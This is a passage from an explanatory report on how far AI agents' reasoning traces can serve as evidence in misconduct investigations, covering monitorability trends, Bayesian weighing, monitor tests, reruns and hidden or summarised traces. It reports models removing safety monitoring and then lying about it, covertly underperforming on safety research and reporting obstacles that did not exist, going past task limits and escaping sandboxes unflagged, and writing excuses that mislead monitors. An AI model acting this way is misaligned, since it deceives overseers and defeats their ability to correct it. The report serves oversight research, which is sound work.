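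Computation can also move out of the text altogether. Pachocki and colleagues measured how well models reason when they write nothing first, and found that this ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it, so a perfect predictor would score 1. The first stage of a model's training is more or less meant to lower this number. So even if a developer never graded a trace, its models would probably do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improved. The researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, though they call both of their measures imperfect proxies.

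They also found that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing text. This is relevant to a dispute about Astra. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, a newspaper opinion piece, describes Astra as looping an interim result through the network several times before it produces a token. Forkast, a trade publication, calls the technique recurrent depth. If a model with L layers goes through them k times per token, it can carry out chains of k × L steps between one written token and the next, and the trace will not record them.

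Press accounts are weak evidence about an unpublished design, and OpenAI disputes part of the story. Al Bayan's *نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخصم والحكم!*, which draws on reporting by Axios, reports that the company says the decline in visible reasoning did not come from a deliberate decision to hide it. OpenAI also writes in the system card that it is quite confident architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. That denial covers Astra's control over its written reasoning and leaves open why Astra can do so much more without writing any. OpenAI does report that the increases in controllability and in what Astra can do without written reasoning are correlated.

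### GPT-6 Astra and the end of 2026

Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compares models on traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the user asked a trivia question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its trace, then gave the correct answer. The trace contained no reasoning about the question, so Astra could evidently answer it without writing any.

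Newer models can also withhold incriminating reasoning when testers instruct them to, as OpenAI acknowledges for Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). This doesn't show that they do so without being told to. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past a monitor.

For most investigations the ordinary results matter more, because a deployer's agent has usually had no instruction to hide anything. Here OpenAI used the tests from Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor:

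| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower monitorability at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher monitorability |
| Everything | Lower monitorability at most output lengths |

Most of the loss in the first row comes from trace length. Astra writes shorter traces, leaves them empty or nearly empty more often, and omits or weakens evidence that the monitor needs. At medium reasoning effort, its traces are much shorter than Sol's, and it does worse on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, several of the gaps largely closed. A deployer might therefore improve its records by choosing a higher effort setting, though this would cost more.

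Two tests still showed a gap at equal length, both resembling the retailer's problem. One involved destructive actions, and the other involved health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. In both, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of it, so the monitor had trouble detecting the influence. However, on the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than Sol's did, so an investigator who kept only the reasoning would have missed the better evidence.

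On coding tasks that the model could complete only by bypassing a constraint, Sol tended to write explicitly that it was doing so, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but is consistent with more motivated reasoning. Some other differences between the models came from faults in the tests, such as a mismatch between a monitor and a grader over which file operation had needed the user's consent, so small gaps on single tests don't mean much.

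AISI used maths problems to measure the shift from text to unwritten computation, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. iFeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's December findings, says Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model managed about 6. Both times are estimates. OpenAI doesn't plan to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off completely, but the ability to solve problems without writing matters even when the model does write. Its trace may then contain the solution, part of it, or a justification composed afterwards.

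Hard tasks still offer some protection against hidden reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text, and concluded that hidden misconduct may be largely limited to things the model can do without reasoning in writing. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the claim about concealment unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right, that limit rises as models become able to do more without written reasoning. On AISI's measure, it rose nearly sevenfold between the earlier models and Astra. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

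Monitorability has declined outside OpenAI too. iFeng reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems was likely to change, and AISI warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

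A deployer that drops the reasoning because it is unreliable would rely on action logs, which can also miss things. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all runs, and the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

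However, giving a monitor the agent's reasoning doesn't always help. In one simulation, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, and it missed more violations with the full reasoning than without it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the model to 17 November.

Traces from tests may also be a poor guide to traces from ordinary use. In another OpenAI study from November, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. Some models also consider who is reading their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less once they learn that a monitor is watching. Telling an agent that its reasoning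 is being kept could therefore mean that less of it appears in the record.

Even so, Astra's traces contain a lot that an action log would not. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt Astra beyond the limits of its task, it considered those limits in every trace and often went past them anyway. Sometimes it asked for permission, received only an automated message and carried on. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning shows that it had recognised the message as automated. Astra also frequently wrote that its surroundings might be simulated. AISI could not yet tell how much this thought influenced Astra's actions, the same difficulty Anthropic had with Mythos 5.

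AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI is studying whether it can undo the rise in controllability in future training runs, and is exploring methods that read a model's activations instead of its text. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it has promised to explain its approach later.

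## How much weight a reasoning trace can bear as evidence

Developers may be able to improve monitorability, but an investigator has to work with the trace the agent has already left. Suppose the retailer suspects that its agent deleted the orders table to raise its score. If the trace gives the score as a reason, that is strong evidence for the suspicion, but the absence of any mention of the score is only weak evidence against it.

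### A stated motive and a missing one

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. Let M mean that the agent was pursuing the score, and T that its trace gives the score as a reason for the deletion. Then:

P(M | T) = P(T | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(T | M) × P(M) + P(T | not M) × P(not M)]

P(M) is the prior, the probability the retailer assigns to the motive before anyone opens the trace. Suppose it is 20 per cent. Suppose also that an agent pursuing the score has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning it (the disclosure rate), and that an agent acting for another reason has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the score anyway (the false-mention rate).

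If there were 1,000 such deletions, the score would have driven 200 of them, and it would appear in 50 of those traces. It would also appear in 8 of the 800 traces from deletions it did not drive. The score would therefore have driven 50 of the 58 deletions whose traces mention it, so a mention raises the retailer's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 86. It would be absent from the other 942 traces but would still have driven 150 of those deletions, so its absence lowers the suspicion only to about 16 per cent.

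A trace that doesn't mention the motive is only weak evidence that the agent lacked it, because most agents leave it out whether or not they have it. Three quarters of the agents with the motive don't mention it, and neither do 99 per cent of those without it. If 90 per cent of the agents with the motive disclosed it, a trace that left it out would lower the probability that the agent had it to about 2.5 per cent, and the retailer could largely dismiss the suspicion.

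Nobody has measured these numbers for an agent like the retailer's. The prior is invented and the 1 per cent is assumed. The 25 per cent is the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, answering test questions in the hint experiment that Exame (2026) describes. AISI's tests of cheating in cybersecurity exercises are closer to the retailer's case because they involve agents. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in about 40 per cent of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no trace in 87 per cent of its own, because its adaptive reasoning lets it decide whether to reason before it acts.

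| Source of the disclosure rate | Disclosure rate | Suspicion after a mention | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, AISI's cheating tests | At most 13% | At most 76% | At least 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hint experiment | 25% | 86% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's cheating tests | About 60% | 94% | 9% |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 96% | 2.5% |

Every row uses the same 20 per cent prior and 1 per cent false-mention rate. The two AISI rows are a rough guide because AISI counted signs of a forbidden act, which an agent may reveal more or less readily than a motive.

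Opus 4.7's figure also shows that an empty trace needs separate treatment. If the model wrote no reasoning, its failure to mention the score is almost no evidence about the motive, and the suspicion should stay near 20 per cent. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks, at its highest reasoning settings, consisted only of tool calls. A useful record would therefore show whether the model wrote no reasoning at a step or wrote some that nobody stored.

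The false-mention rate matters even more to the value of a confession. At a rate of 5 per cent instead of 1, a mention raises the suspicion only to 56 per cent, and at 10 per cent, only to 38. A false mention can occur when an agent considers the score but deletes the table for another reason, or when a reader mistakes a passing remark about disk space for a motive. A model can also give a wrong account of itself, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when it called the internet a simulation. The investigator can keep the rate down by counting only passages where the agent gives the score as a reason for this particular deletion.

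How much it matters that a trace doesn't mention a motive also depends on the motive. An agent that simply preferred the biggest table might rarely mention that preference, while one that spent twenty steps creating and deleting dummy tables to raise the figure might mention its aim more often. A trace that doesn't mention the motive would therefore be better evidence against the second motive than the first.

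Traces kept from other runs add less evidence than one might hope, because a model that leaves the score out of one trace will probably leave it out of the next for the same reason. Suppose the retailer finds ten suspicious deletions with a common cause, and none of the ten traces mentions the score. If the omissions were independent, the probability that the suspicion is right would fall to about 1.5 per cent. Since they probably aren't, it could be much closer to 16 per cent.

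### Monitors with and without the reasoning

We can't learn from Bayes' rule how often the reasoning helps a reader in practice. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack thought it had helped them a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that their work would have been badly hampered without it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Controlled comparisons test how much the reasoning helps by giving the same monitor different parts of the same record.

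OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* made such a comparison using 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, received one of three versions of each record: only the reasoning, with no tool calls, tool results or final answer; only the actions and the answer; or everything. The researchers scored the monitor by g-mean², the product of its true positive and true negative rates.

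They chose this score because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor that correctly classifies 99 per cent of records with misconduct and 99 per cent of those without it scores 0.98, however rare misconduct is. The same monitor's score on F1, a more common measure, falls sharply as misconduct becomes rarer, so a well-behaved model could look harder to monitor than it is.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the agent's reasoning alone than with its actions and answer alone, even though a monitor that sees only the reasoning can't see what the agent actually did. Monitors generally did best with all three. When OpenAI let monitors think for longer about o4-mini, an older reasoning model, their scores rose faster if they could read its reasoning. The researchers judged monitorability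 to be generally quite low when monitors had only the actions or a short reasoning trace.

The tests with hints are closest to the retailer's problem, because the monitor has to determine whether something influenced the agent. The researchers ran the agent with and without a hint but told the monitor in both cases that the agent had received one. A monitor that always attributed the answer to the hint would therefore be wrong on the runs without one. The researchers also wrote some records by hand in which the agent mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer, but reaches that answer for another reason. The monitor rarely attributed the answer to the hint in these records, so its verdicts did not depend only on whether the hint was mentioned.

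Monitoring worked poorly in two kinds of test. In the first, the agent judged real anecdotes from people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, and the monitor had to detect whether the agent was siding with the user. Monitorability was very low. In the second, the agent lacked tools or essential information, and the monitor had to detect whether it had lied about finishing. Such a lie takes no planning, so some traces contained no sign of it. The retailer's agent could also have written its false report of a completed cleanup without any planning that would show in its trace.

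These results mostly concern OpenAI models from 2025. The researchers tested other developers' models only without tools, and they left out Claude 4 and recent Gemini models because customers could get only summaries of those models' reasoning.

A newer result points the other way. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the action log and 51 per cent when also given the full reasoning, according to Exame's account of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If the monitor never raised a false alarm, its g-mean² would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.49. False alarms would lower both scores, but Exame doesn't give their rate. Without it, we can't tell whether the monitor became worse at distinguishing violations from permitted acts or just more reluctant to flag anything.

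According to Exame, the card omits the number of records and the reason the monitor did worse. If both rounded percentages are simple shares of the same set of records, the set contained at least 37, and a gap of 32 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The missing explanation is a bigger problem, because without it nobody can say whether other monitors would make the same mistake or whether a different prompt would prevent it.

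Both models also come from the same family. AISI warns that related models may share blind spots, so a monitor may accept the same flawed arguments as the agent. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another developer might have done better, but the test can't show that.

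When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, its monitor also flagged far fewer actions once it could read the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News report, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the case of the deleted table, the reasoning is the main clue because the log fits all four explanations.

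Other evidence still favours reading the reasoning. Exame mentions research from ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the reasoning exposed problems that monitors missed when they saw only actions. The AI newsletter thezvi, discussing the same system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

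The two sets of results are compatible if traces can both expose misconduct and excuse it. When an agent in OpenAI's tests wrote "choose C to be wrong", it gave the monitor information that its actions didn't contain. An agent that writes that its target is simulated, or that someone has approved its plan, gives the monitor an excuse for an action that might otherwise have looked suspicious. In AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and sometimes took an automated reply as approval. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Excuses in traces might explain the 51 per cent, but no published evidence confirms this.

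An admission in a reasoning trace is stronger evidence than an excuse. Agents have little reason to invent evidence against themselves, but they may give an excuse whether or not it is true, so a false excuse is probably much more likely to appear in a trace than a false admission.

### Checking the trace against the log

Many sentences in a trace make claims that other records can confirm or contradict. In the retailer's case, the investigator could go through the reasoning before step 58 and sort the claims like this:

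| Claim in the trace | What to check |
|---|---|
| "This table also appears in the backup." | Whether the listing at step 31 contains the name, and whether the agent wrote the sentence after seeing it |
| "Nobody has used it since last week." | The database's own log, and whether the agent ran any query that could have told it this |
| "The user wants old tables removed." | The wording of the instruction |
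| "I am deleting it because it is a copy." | The facts about the copy, but not the "because" |

Whether a false claim suggests dishonesty depends on what the agent had seen when it made the claim. If it wrote that nobody was using the table without ever checking, it was careless or looking for an excuse. If a query had just returned that morning's orders, an honest mistake is much less likely. Timing also matters, because the agent may have made up a reason afterwards if it first appears at step 59.

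When checking a reasoning trace, the investigator should prefer records that the agent could not write to, such as the database's own log. Some of the Hugging Face attackers made their logs show one command while another ran, so a match with a log the agent could write to is weak evidence that the trace is accurate.

An incident at OpenAI on 6 October shows how much this kind of checking can establish. A developer asked GPT-6 Astra to carry over a method from a reference program into the developer's code. The reference program had no safety monitoring, and Astra removed the monitoring from the developer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitoring, Astra said no.

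The code was enough to prove that answer false, but the reasoning added evidence of what Astra had considered, which the code could not provide. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, says that Astra had thought about protecting the monitoring but took the assignment as permission to remove it. The record also contained a message from another agent telling Astra not to switch the monitor off even temporarily, which makes it harder to believe that Astra innocently misread the assignment.

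Even with all this material, OpenAI does not yet have a satisfactory explanation. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the company said it was developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring and use motivated reasoning to justify it. Checking the facts can show that an agent's account is false, but even when the account is true, several motives may still fit it.

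### The order of reading and the choice of readers

The investigator should read the actions before the reasoning, because reading the reasoning can lead them to drop a justified suspicion. At the retailer, the investigator would go through the 60 steps without the reasoning, write down a probability for each of the four explanations, and only then read the trace. If the probability of score-chasing falls from 40 per cent to 5, the investigator can look for the sentence responsible and ask whether it contains a fact or only an excuse.

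Automated monitoring allows a similar safeguard. One monitor reads only the actions, another reads everything, and the system raises an alarm if either flags a violation. Together they can't miss more violations than the better monitor would alone, so in AISI's simulation they would have missed at most 19 per cent. They would also produce every false alarm that either monitor raised, and somebody would have to deal with them.

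Adding readers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two independent readers that each miss 19 per cent of violations would together miss about 4 per cent. If they miss the same violations, the figure stays at 19 per cent. Shared mistakes matter here because, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes, monitoring typically means that one frontier agent reviews another. A model from a different developer is a better second reader than a newer model from the same developer. People should read the passages the conclusion depends on, along with some chosen at random, because a model that selects every passage also controls what they don't see.

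The retailer can also test its readers before trusting them, by adapting OpenAI's method of telling the monitor about a hint that wasn't there. The investigator takes traces from ordinary cleanup runs whose notes files contained no planted line, tells the readers that the files did contain one, and counts how often they blame it. That rate estimates how often readers find a cause that did not exist, and would be a better input to Bayes' rule than an assumed 1 per cent, at least for the planted-line explanation.

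### Questioning the agent again

An investigator who has the original trace can use it to get more evidence from the same model. OpenAI tried this by keeping the prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and adding a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors generally did better when they could also read the reasoning the model wrote in response. The gain was larger when the model had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question increased the gain further.

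Monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply than when they saw the reasoning behind it. AISI also found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and The Decoder reports that they called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half the cases. An investigator who can question the agent but sees only its replies therefore lacks the more useful evidence.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it tried only a few kinds of question. The method suits an investigation because it takes no work until something goes wrong, but it requires somebody to have kept the original reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model would have to infer its motives from its actions, much as an outsider would.

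### Rerunning the agent without the suspected cause

A rerun tests a cause without relying on what the agent wrote about it. The investigator restores the agent to a saved point and lets it continue many times, then repeats this with the suspected cause, such as a planted line, removed. If the agent still deletes the table about as often, the line probably did not matter much.

*Monitoring Monitorability* includes a formula that suits this purpose. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the suspected cause in which the agent deletes the table, and p₀ the share without it. Then:

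minimum share of deletions due to the cause = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose the agent deletes the table in 60 of 100 reruns with the planted line and in 15 of 100 without it. The line accounts for at least (60 − 15) ÷ 60, or 75 per cent, of the deletions in the first group. This estimate ignores chance variation and assumes that the line never makes a deletion less likely. With only 10 reruns of each kind, a similar pattern, such as 6 deletions with the line and 2 without it, could fairly easily be luck.

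The true share can be higher than the minimum. In the paper's example, a model follows a hint 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It gives the hinted answer in 25 per cent of runs without the hint and 85 per cent of runs with it. For the runs with the hint, the formula gives a minimum of 71 per cent, but the hint caused 94 per cent of the hinted answers. The formula gives the exact share only when the behaviour never occurs without the suspected cause.

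It is easy to choose the wrong saved point. The agent read the planted line at step 12, and by step 57 it might have repeated the instruction several times in its own reasoning. Deleting the line from the file at that stage would leave those copies in the agent's context, so the rerun has to start before step 12, or the investigator has to remove every later reference too. The rerun should start before step 31 to test the backup explanation, and for the score, before the first deletion, when the agent first saw the figure for disk space.

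In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible cause was that the instructions left the limits of the task unclear, so AISI rewrote them to say that anything not listed was out of bounds. Financial Express reports that the attacks then fell substantially, though Help Net Security adds that Astra still occasionally completed them. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

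Changing a suspected cause can also reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when the framing was about capabilities, according to results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

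That experiment shows that the framing mattered, but not why. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that Astra might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. The traces that hinted at the problem usually contained only a brief ethical doubt. An investigator reading only those traces could easily have overlooked it, but it becomes useful once the experiment has shown where to look.

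Reruns have limits too, because they show what the agent tends to do from a given point, while the retailer wants to know what happened on one occasion. If the agent deletes the table in 15 per cent of runs without the planted line, it might have deleted it that time even without the line. The agent might also behave differently if the copy of the retailer's systems looks artificial. AISI names the agent's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its own results.

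To rerun the agent, the investigator needs a good log, the same version of the model, the files and database as they stood at the saved point, and the agent's context up to then, including its reasoning. The retailer can restore its own systems from backups, but it may hold the reasoning only in encrypted form. In that case, it can't find or remove the sentences in which the agent repeated the planted line.

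## What developers release in place of the raw reasoning

Before September 2024, a customer who asked a model to reason step by step got the reasoning as part of the answer. That month OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which wrote its reasoning separately from its answer. OpenAI decided to show customers only a model-generated summary of that reasoning, though its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included raw traces from several difficult problems as demonstrations.

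### From o1's summaries to empty fields

OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw reasoning included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. For monitoring to work, OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or to please readers. Reasoning without that training might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see.

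The monitoring argument is a good reason to keep raw traces from consumers, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a company investigating its own agent. Reading a trace after the run puts no pressure on the model's training unless the developer later trains on readers' complaints. The competitive argument for withholding traces applies to the retailer as much as to anyone else, because a trace that reaches a customer can also reach a rival. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for distillation.

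OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. This helps a user who wants a solution to a maths problem more than it helps someone investigating a mistake, because a model trained to repeat useful ideas will rarely repeat the thought that led to the mistake. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on launch day, Willison objected that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

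Two other developers at first returned the full reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and returned R1's full reasoning through its own service. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next month and also returned the model's full reasoning. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began to summarise long traces. It said at the time that only about 5 per cent needed summarising and that the rest were short enough to show in full.

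Today Anthropic returns readable reasoning only as a summary, and many models don't return even that by default. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and most earlier models include the summary unless the deployer turns it off. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the default is a reasoning block with an empty text field. A deployer who wants a summary has to know to change one setting before the run.

Users can easily miss that a developer has replaced the raw reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves its sessions to disk. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his saved logs to read the agent's reasoning and finding a string of about 600 encrypted characters instead of text.

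### What a deployer receives

| Developer | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | If the deployer requests it | If the deployer requests it |
| Anthropic | No | On request for recent models, by default for older ones | With every reasoning block |
| Google | No | Optional, and sometimes empty | With every reasoning step |
| xAI (Grok 4, in 2025) | No | No | If the deployer requests it |
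| DeepSeek R1, or another open-weight model that the deployer runs itself | Yes | Only if the deployer writes one | No need for it |

The xAI row may not apply to later Grok models. DeepSeek can change what its own service returns, but it can't cut off access to the raw trace for a deployer that already runs the open-weight model on its own machines.

OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning only if the deployer asks for them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, some customers must also verify their organisation first. Documentation from Vercel, a hosting company, lists a similar summary setting for GPT-6 Astra.

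Google attaches an encrypted signature to every reasoning step of its Gemini models, even when the model has hardly reasoned. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary of the reasoning may be empty because of the deployer's settings, because the model reasoned too little, or because the reasoning involved material such as images.

A retailer that kept the default settings could therefore finish a 60-step run on a recent Claude or OpenAI model and have no readable reasoning. It would still pay for all 40,000 reasoning tokens, because both developers charge for the full trace regardless of how much of it they return.

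### How encrypted reasoning travels

With encrypted reasoning, one step of the retailer's run on Anthropic's system would go like this:

1. The retailer's software sends the instruction, the list of tools and the conversation so far to Anthropic's server.
2. The model writes its reasoning there, followed by a tool call such as "list the files in this folder". The server encrypts the full reasoning and returns it with the tool call. If the retailer has asked for a summary, that comes back too.
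3. The retailer's software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, including the encrypted block exactly as it arrived.
4. The server checks that the block came from a Claude model, decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context. The model continues from there.

By step 58, the retailer's software may have sent the reasoning from step 12 back dozens of times. The retailer can store the encrypted block indefinitely but isn't meant to be able to read it, because Anthropic holds the key. However, The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that researchers have recovered hidden reasoning from some encrypted blocks.

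Google uses a similar exchange, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* lists the signature as a requirement when Gemini 3 Pro calls a tool. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so the deployer's next request needs only the identifier of the previous response. This can leave the deployer without even an encrypted copy of the reasoning unless they ask for one in each request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving the model its earlier reasoning because this improves performance and lowers cost.

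Developers built these blocks for running agents, so the blocks are awkward to use as an archive. Only certain Claude models can read a given block. For example, no model other than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read a block that either of them produced. Blocks from several recent models also work only in the account that created them or in a linked one. If a retailer gave its stored blocks from these models to an outside investigator, the investigator could not use them without access to the retailer's account or a linked one.

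When a model can't read a block, Anthropic's server drops it without an error message. Suppose the retailer sends the old conversation to a newer model a year later and asks why the agent deleted the table. The newer model might give a plausible answer based only on the actions, without mentioning that the original reasoning was missing. The retailer might notice the omission from the bill, because Anthropic charges only for the blocks the model receives.

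### Who writes the summaries

A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries and the agent never sees them, so the agent can't correct a mistake in a summary, and the mistake can't affect what the agent does next. A summary can still be written in the first person. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model had to name the capital of France, and the summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". A reader could easily mistake this for a quotation from the trace.

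The summariser has to leave things out. At 80 words for each of the retailer's 60 steps, it would reduce a trace of roughly 30,000 words to 4,800. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. Someone watching the agent wants to know what it is doing, while an investigator may care most about a doubt that the agent raised once and dropped.

The summariser may also have to interpret unclear text. In tests that OpenAI published in Astra's system card, AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models and uses unclear phrases more often. AISI expects that some, but not all, of these phrases would make sense in context. Suppose the retailer's agent had written "orders dup in bkp? drop ok, frees most" before it deleted the table. A summariser could reasonably turn this into "Removing a duplicate table to free space".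 This is easier to read, but it leaves out the question mark, which was the only sign that the agent wasn't sure. "Frees most" might also have pointed to the cleanup score, while "to free space" sounds like routine work.

Summaries from different dates may not be comparable either. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, warns that the summariser's prompt can change. If summaries mentioned the disk-space figure less often from one month to the next, the retailer couldn't tell whether the agent or the summariser had changed. In older Claude models, the first few lines of a summary are also more detailed than the rest, so a reason that appears late in a long block gets less space.

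Anthropic may encrypt parts of a trace for safety reasons and return them in a separate type of block, which has no summary or other readable text whatever the settings. Software that saves only ordinary reasoning blocks will lose these parts without anyone noticing.

Neither Anthropic's claim about key ideas nor OpenAI's guide includes a measured error rate. A developer could measure one fairly easily because it has both the raw traces and the summaries. It could take runs where the cause of some behaviour is known and compare how often the same monitor identifies that cause from the traces and from the summaries. Deployers can't run this test on a closed model. They could test a summariser on an open-weight model, but the result might not apply to another developer's summariser or to a trace as terse as Astra's.

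Omissions and alterations damage the evidence in different ways. Take the earlier example, with its 20 per cent prior, 25 per cent disclosure rate and 1 per cent false-mention rate. Suppose that the summariser drops half of all mentions, whether true or false:

| Record | Suspicion if the score appears | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 86% | 16% |
| Summary that drops half of all mentions | 86% | 18% |
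| Summary that also adds the score wrongly, so that 5% of the other agents seem to mention it | 38% | 19% |

A summary that only omits parts of the agent's reasoning can still include a convincing admission, although the retailer will see such admissions half as often. A summariser that adds a motive the agent never stated does more damage, because the retailer can no longer rely on the admissions it does see. I would therefore worry more about fluent rewriting than about the summary's length, and a developer's test should report omissions and additions separately.

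### When the summary doesn't arrive

When AISI tested Astra, it found that OpenAI's service did not consistently return reasoning summaries. Up to 80 per cent were missing on long simulated hacking runs. AISI had planned to use the summaries to monitor such tests, and it warned that this kind of monitoring could suffer if the gaps also occurred in ordinary use. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported the finding in September 2026.

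The 80 per cent is the worst result rather than an average, and it comes from hacking exercises in a short period of testing, so the retailer can't use it to predict how many summaries to expect from a database cleanup. The problem is older than Astra. In August 2025, customers complained of empty summaries from o3 and GPT-5 in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. One of them listed an o3 response with 12 empty summaries.

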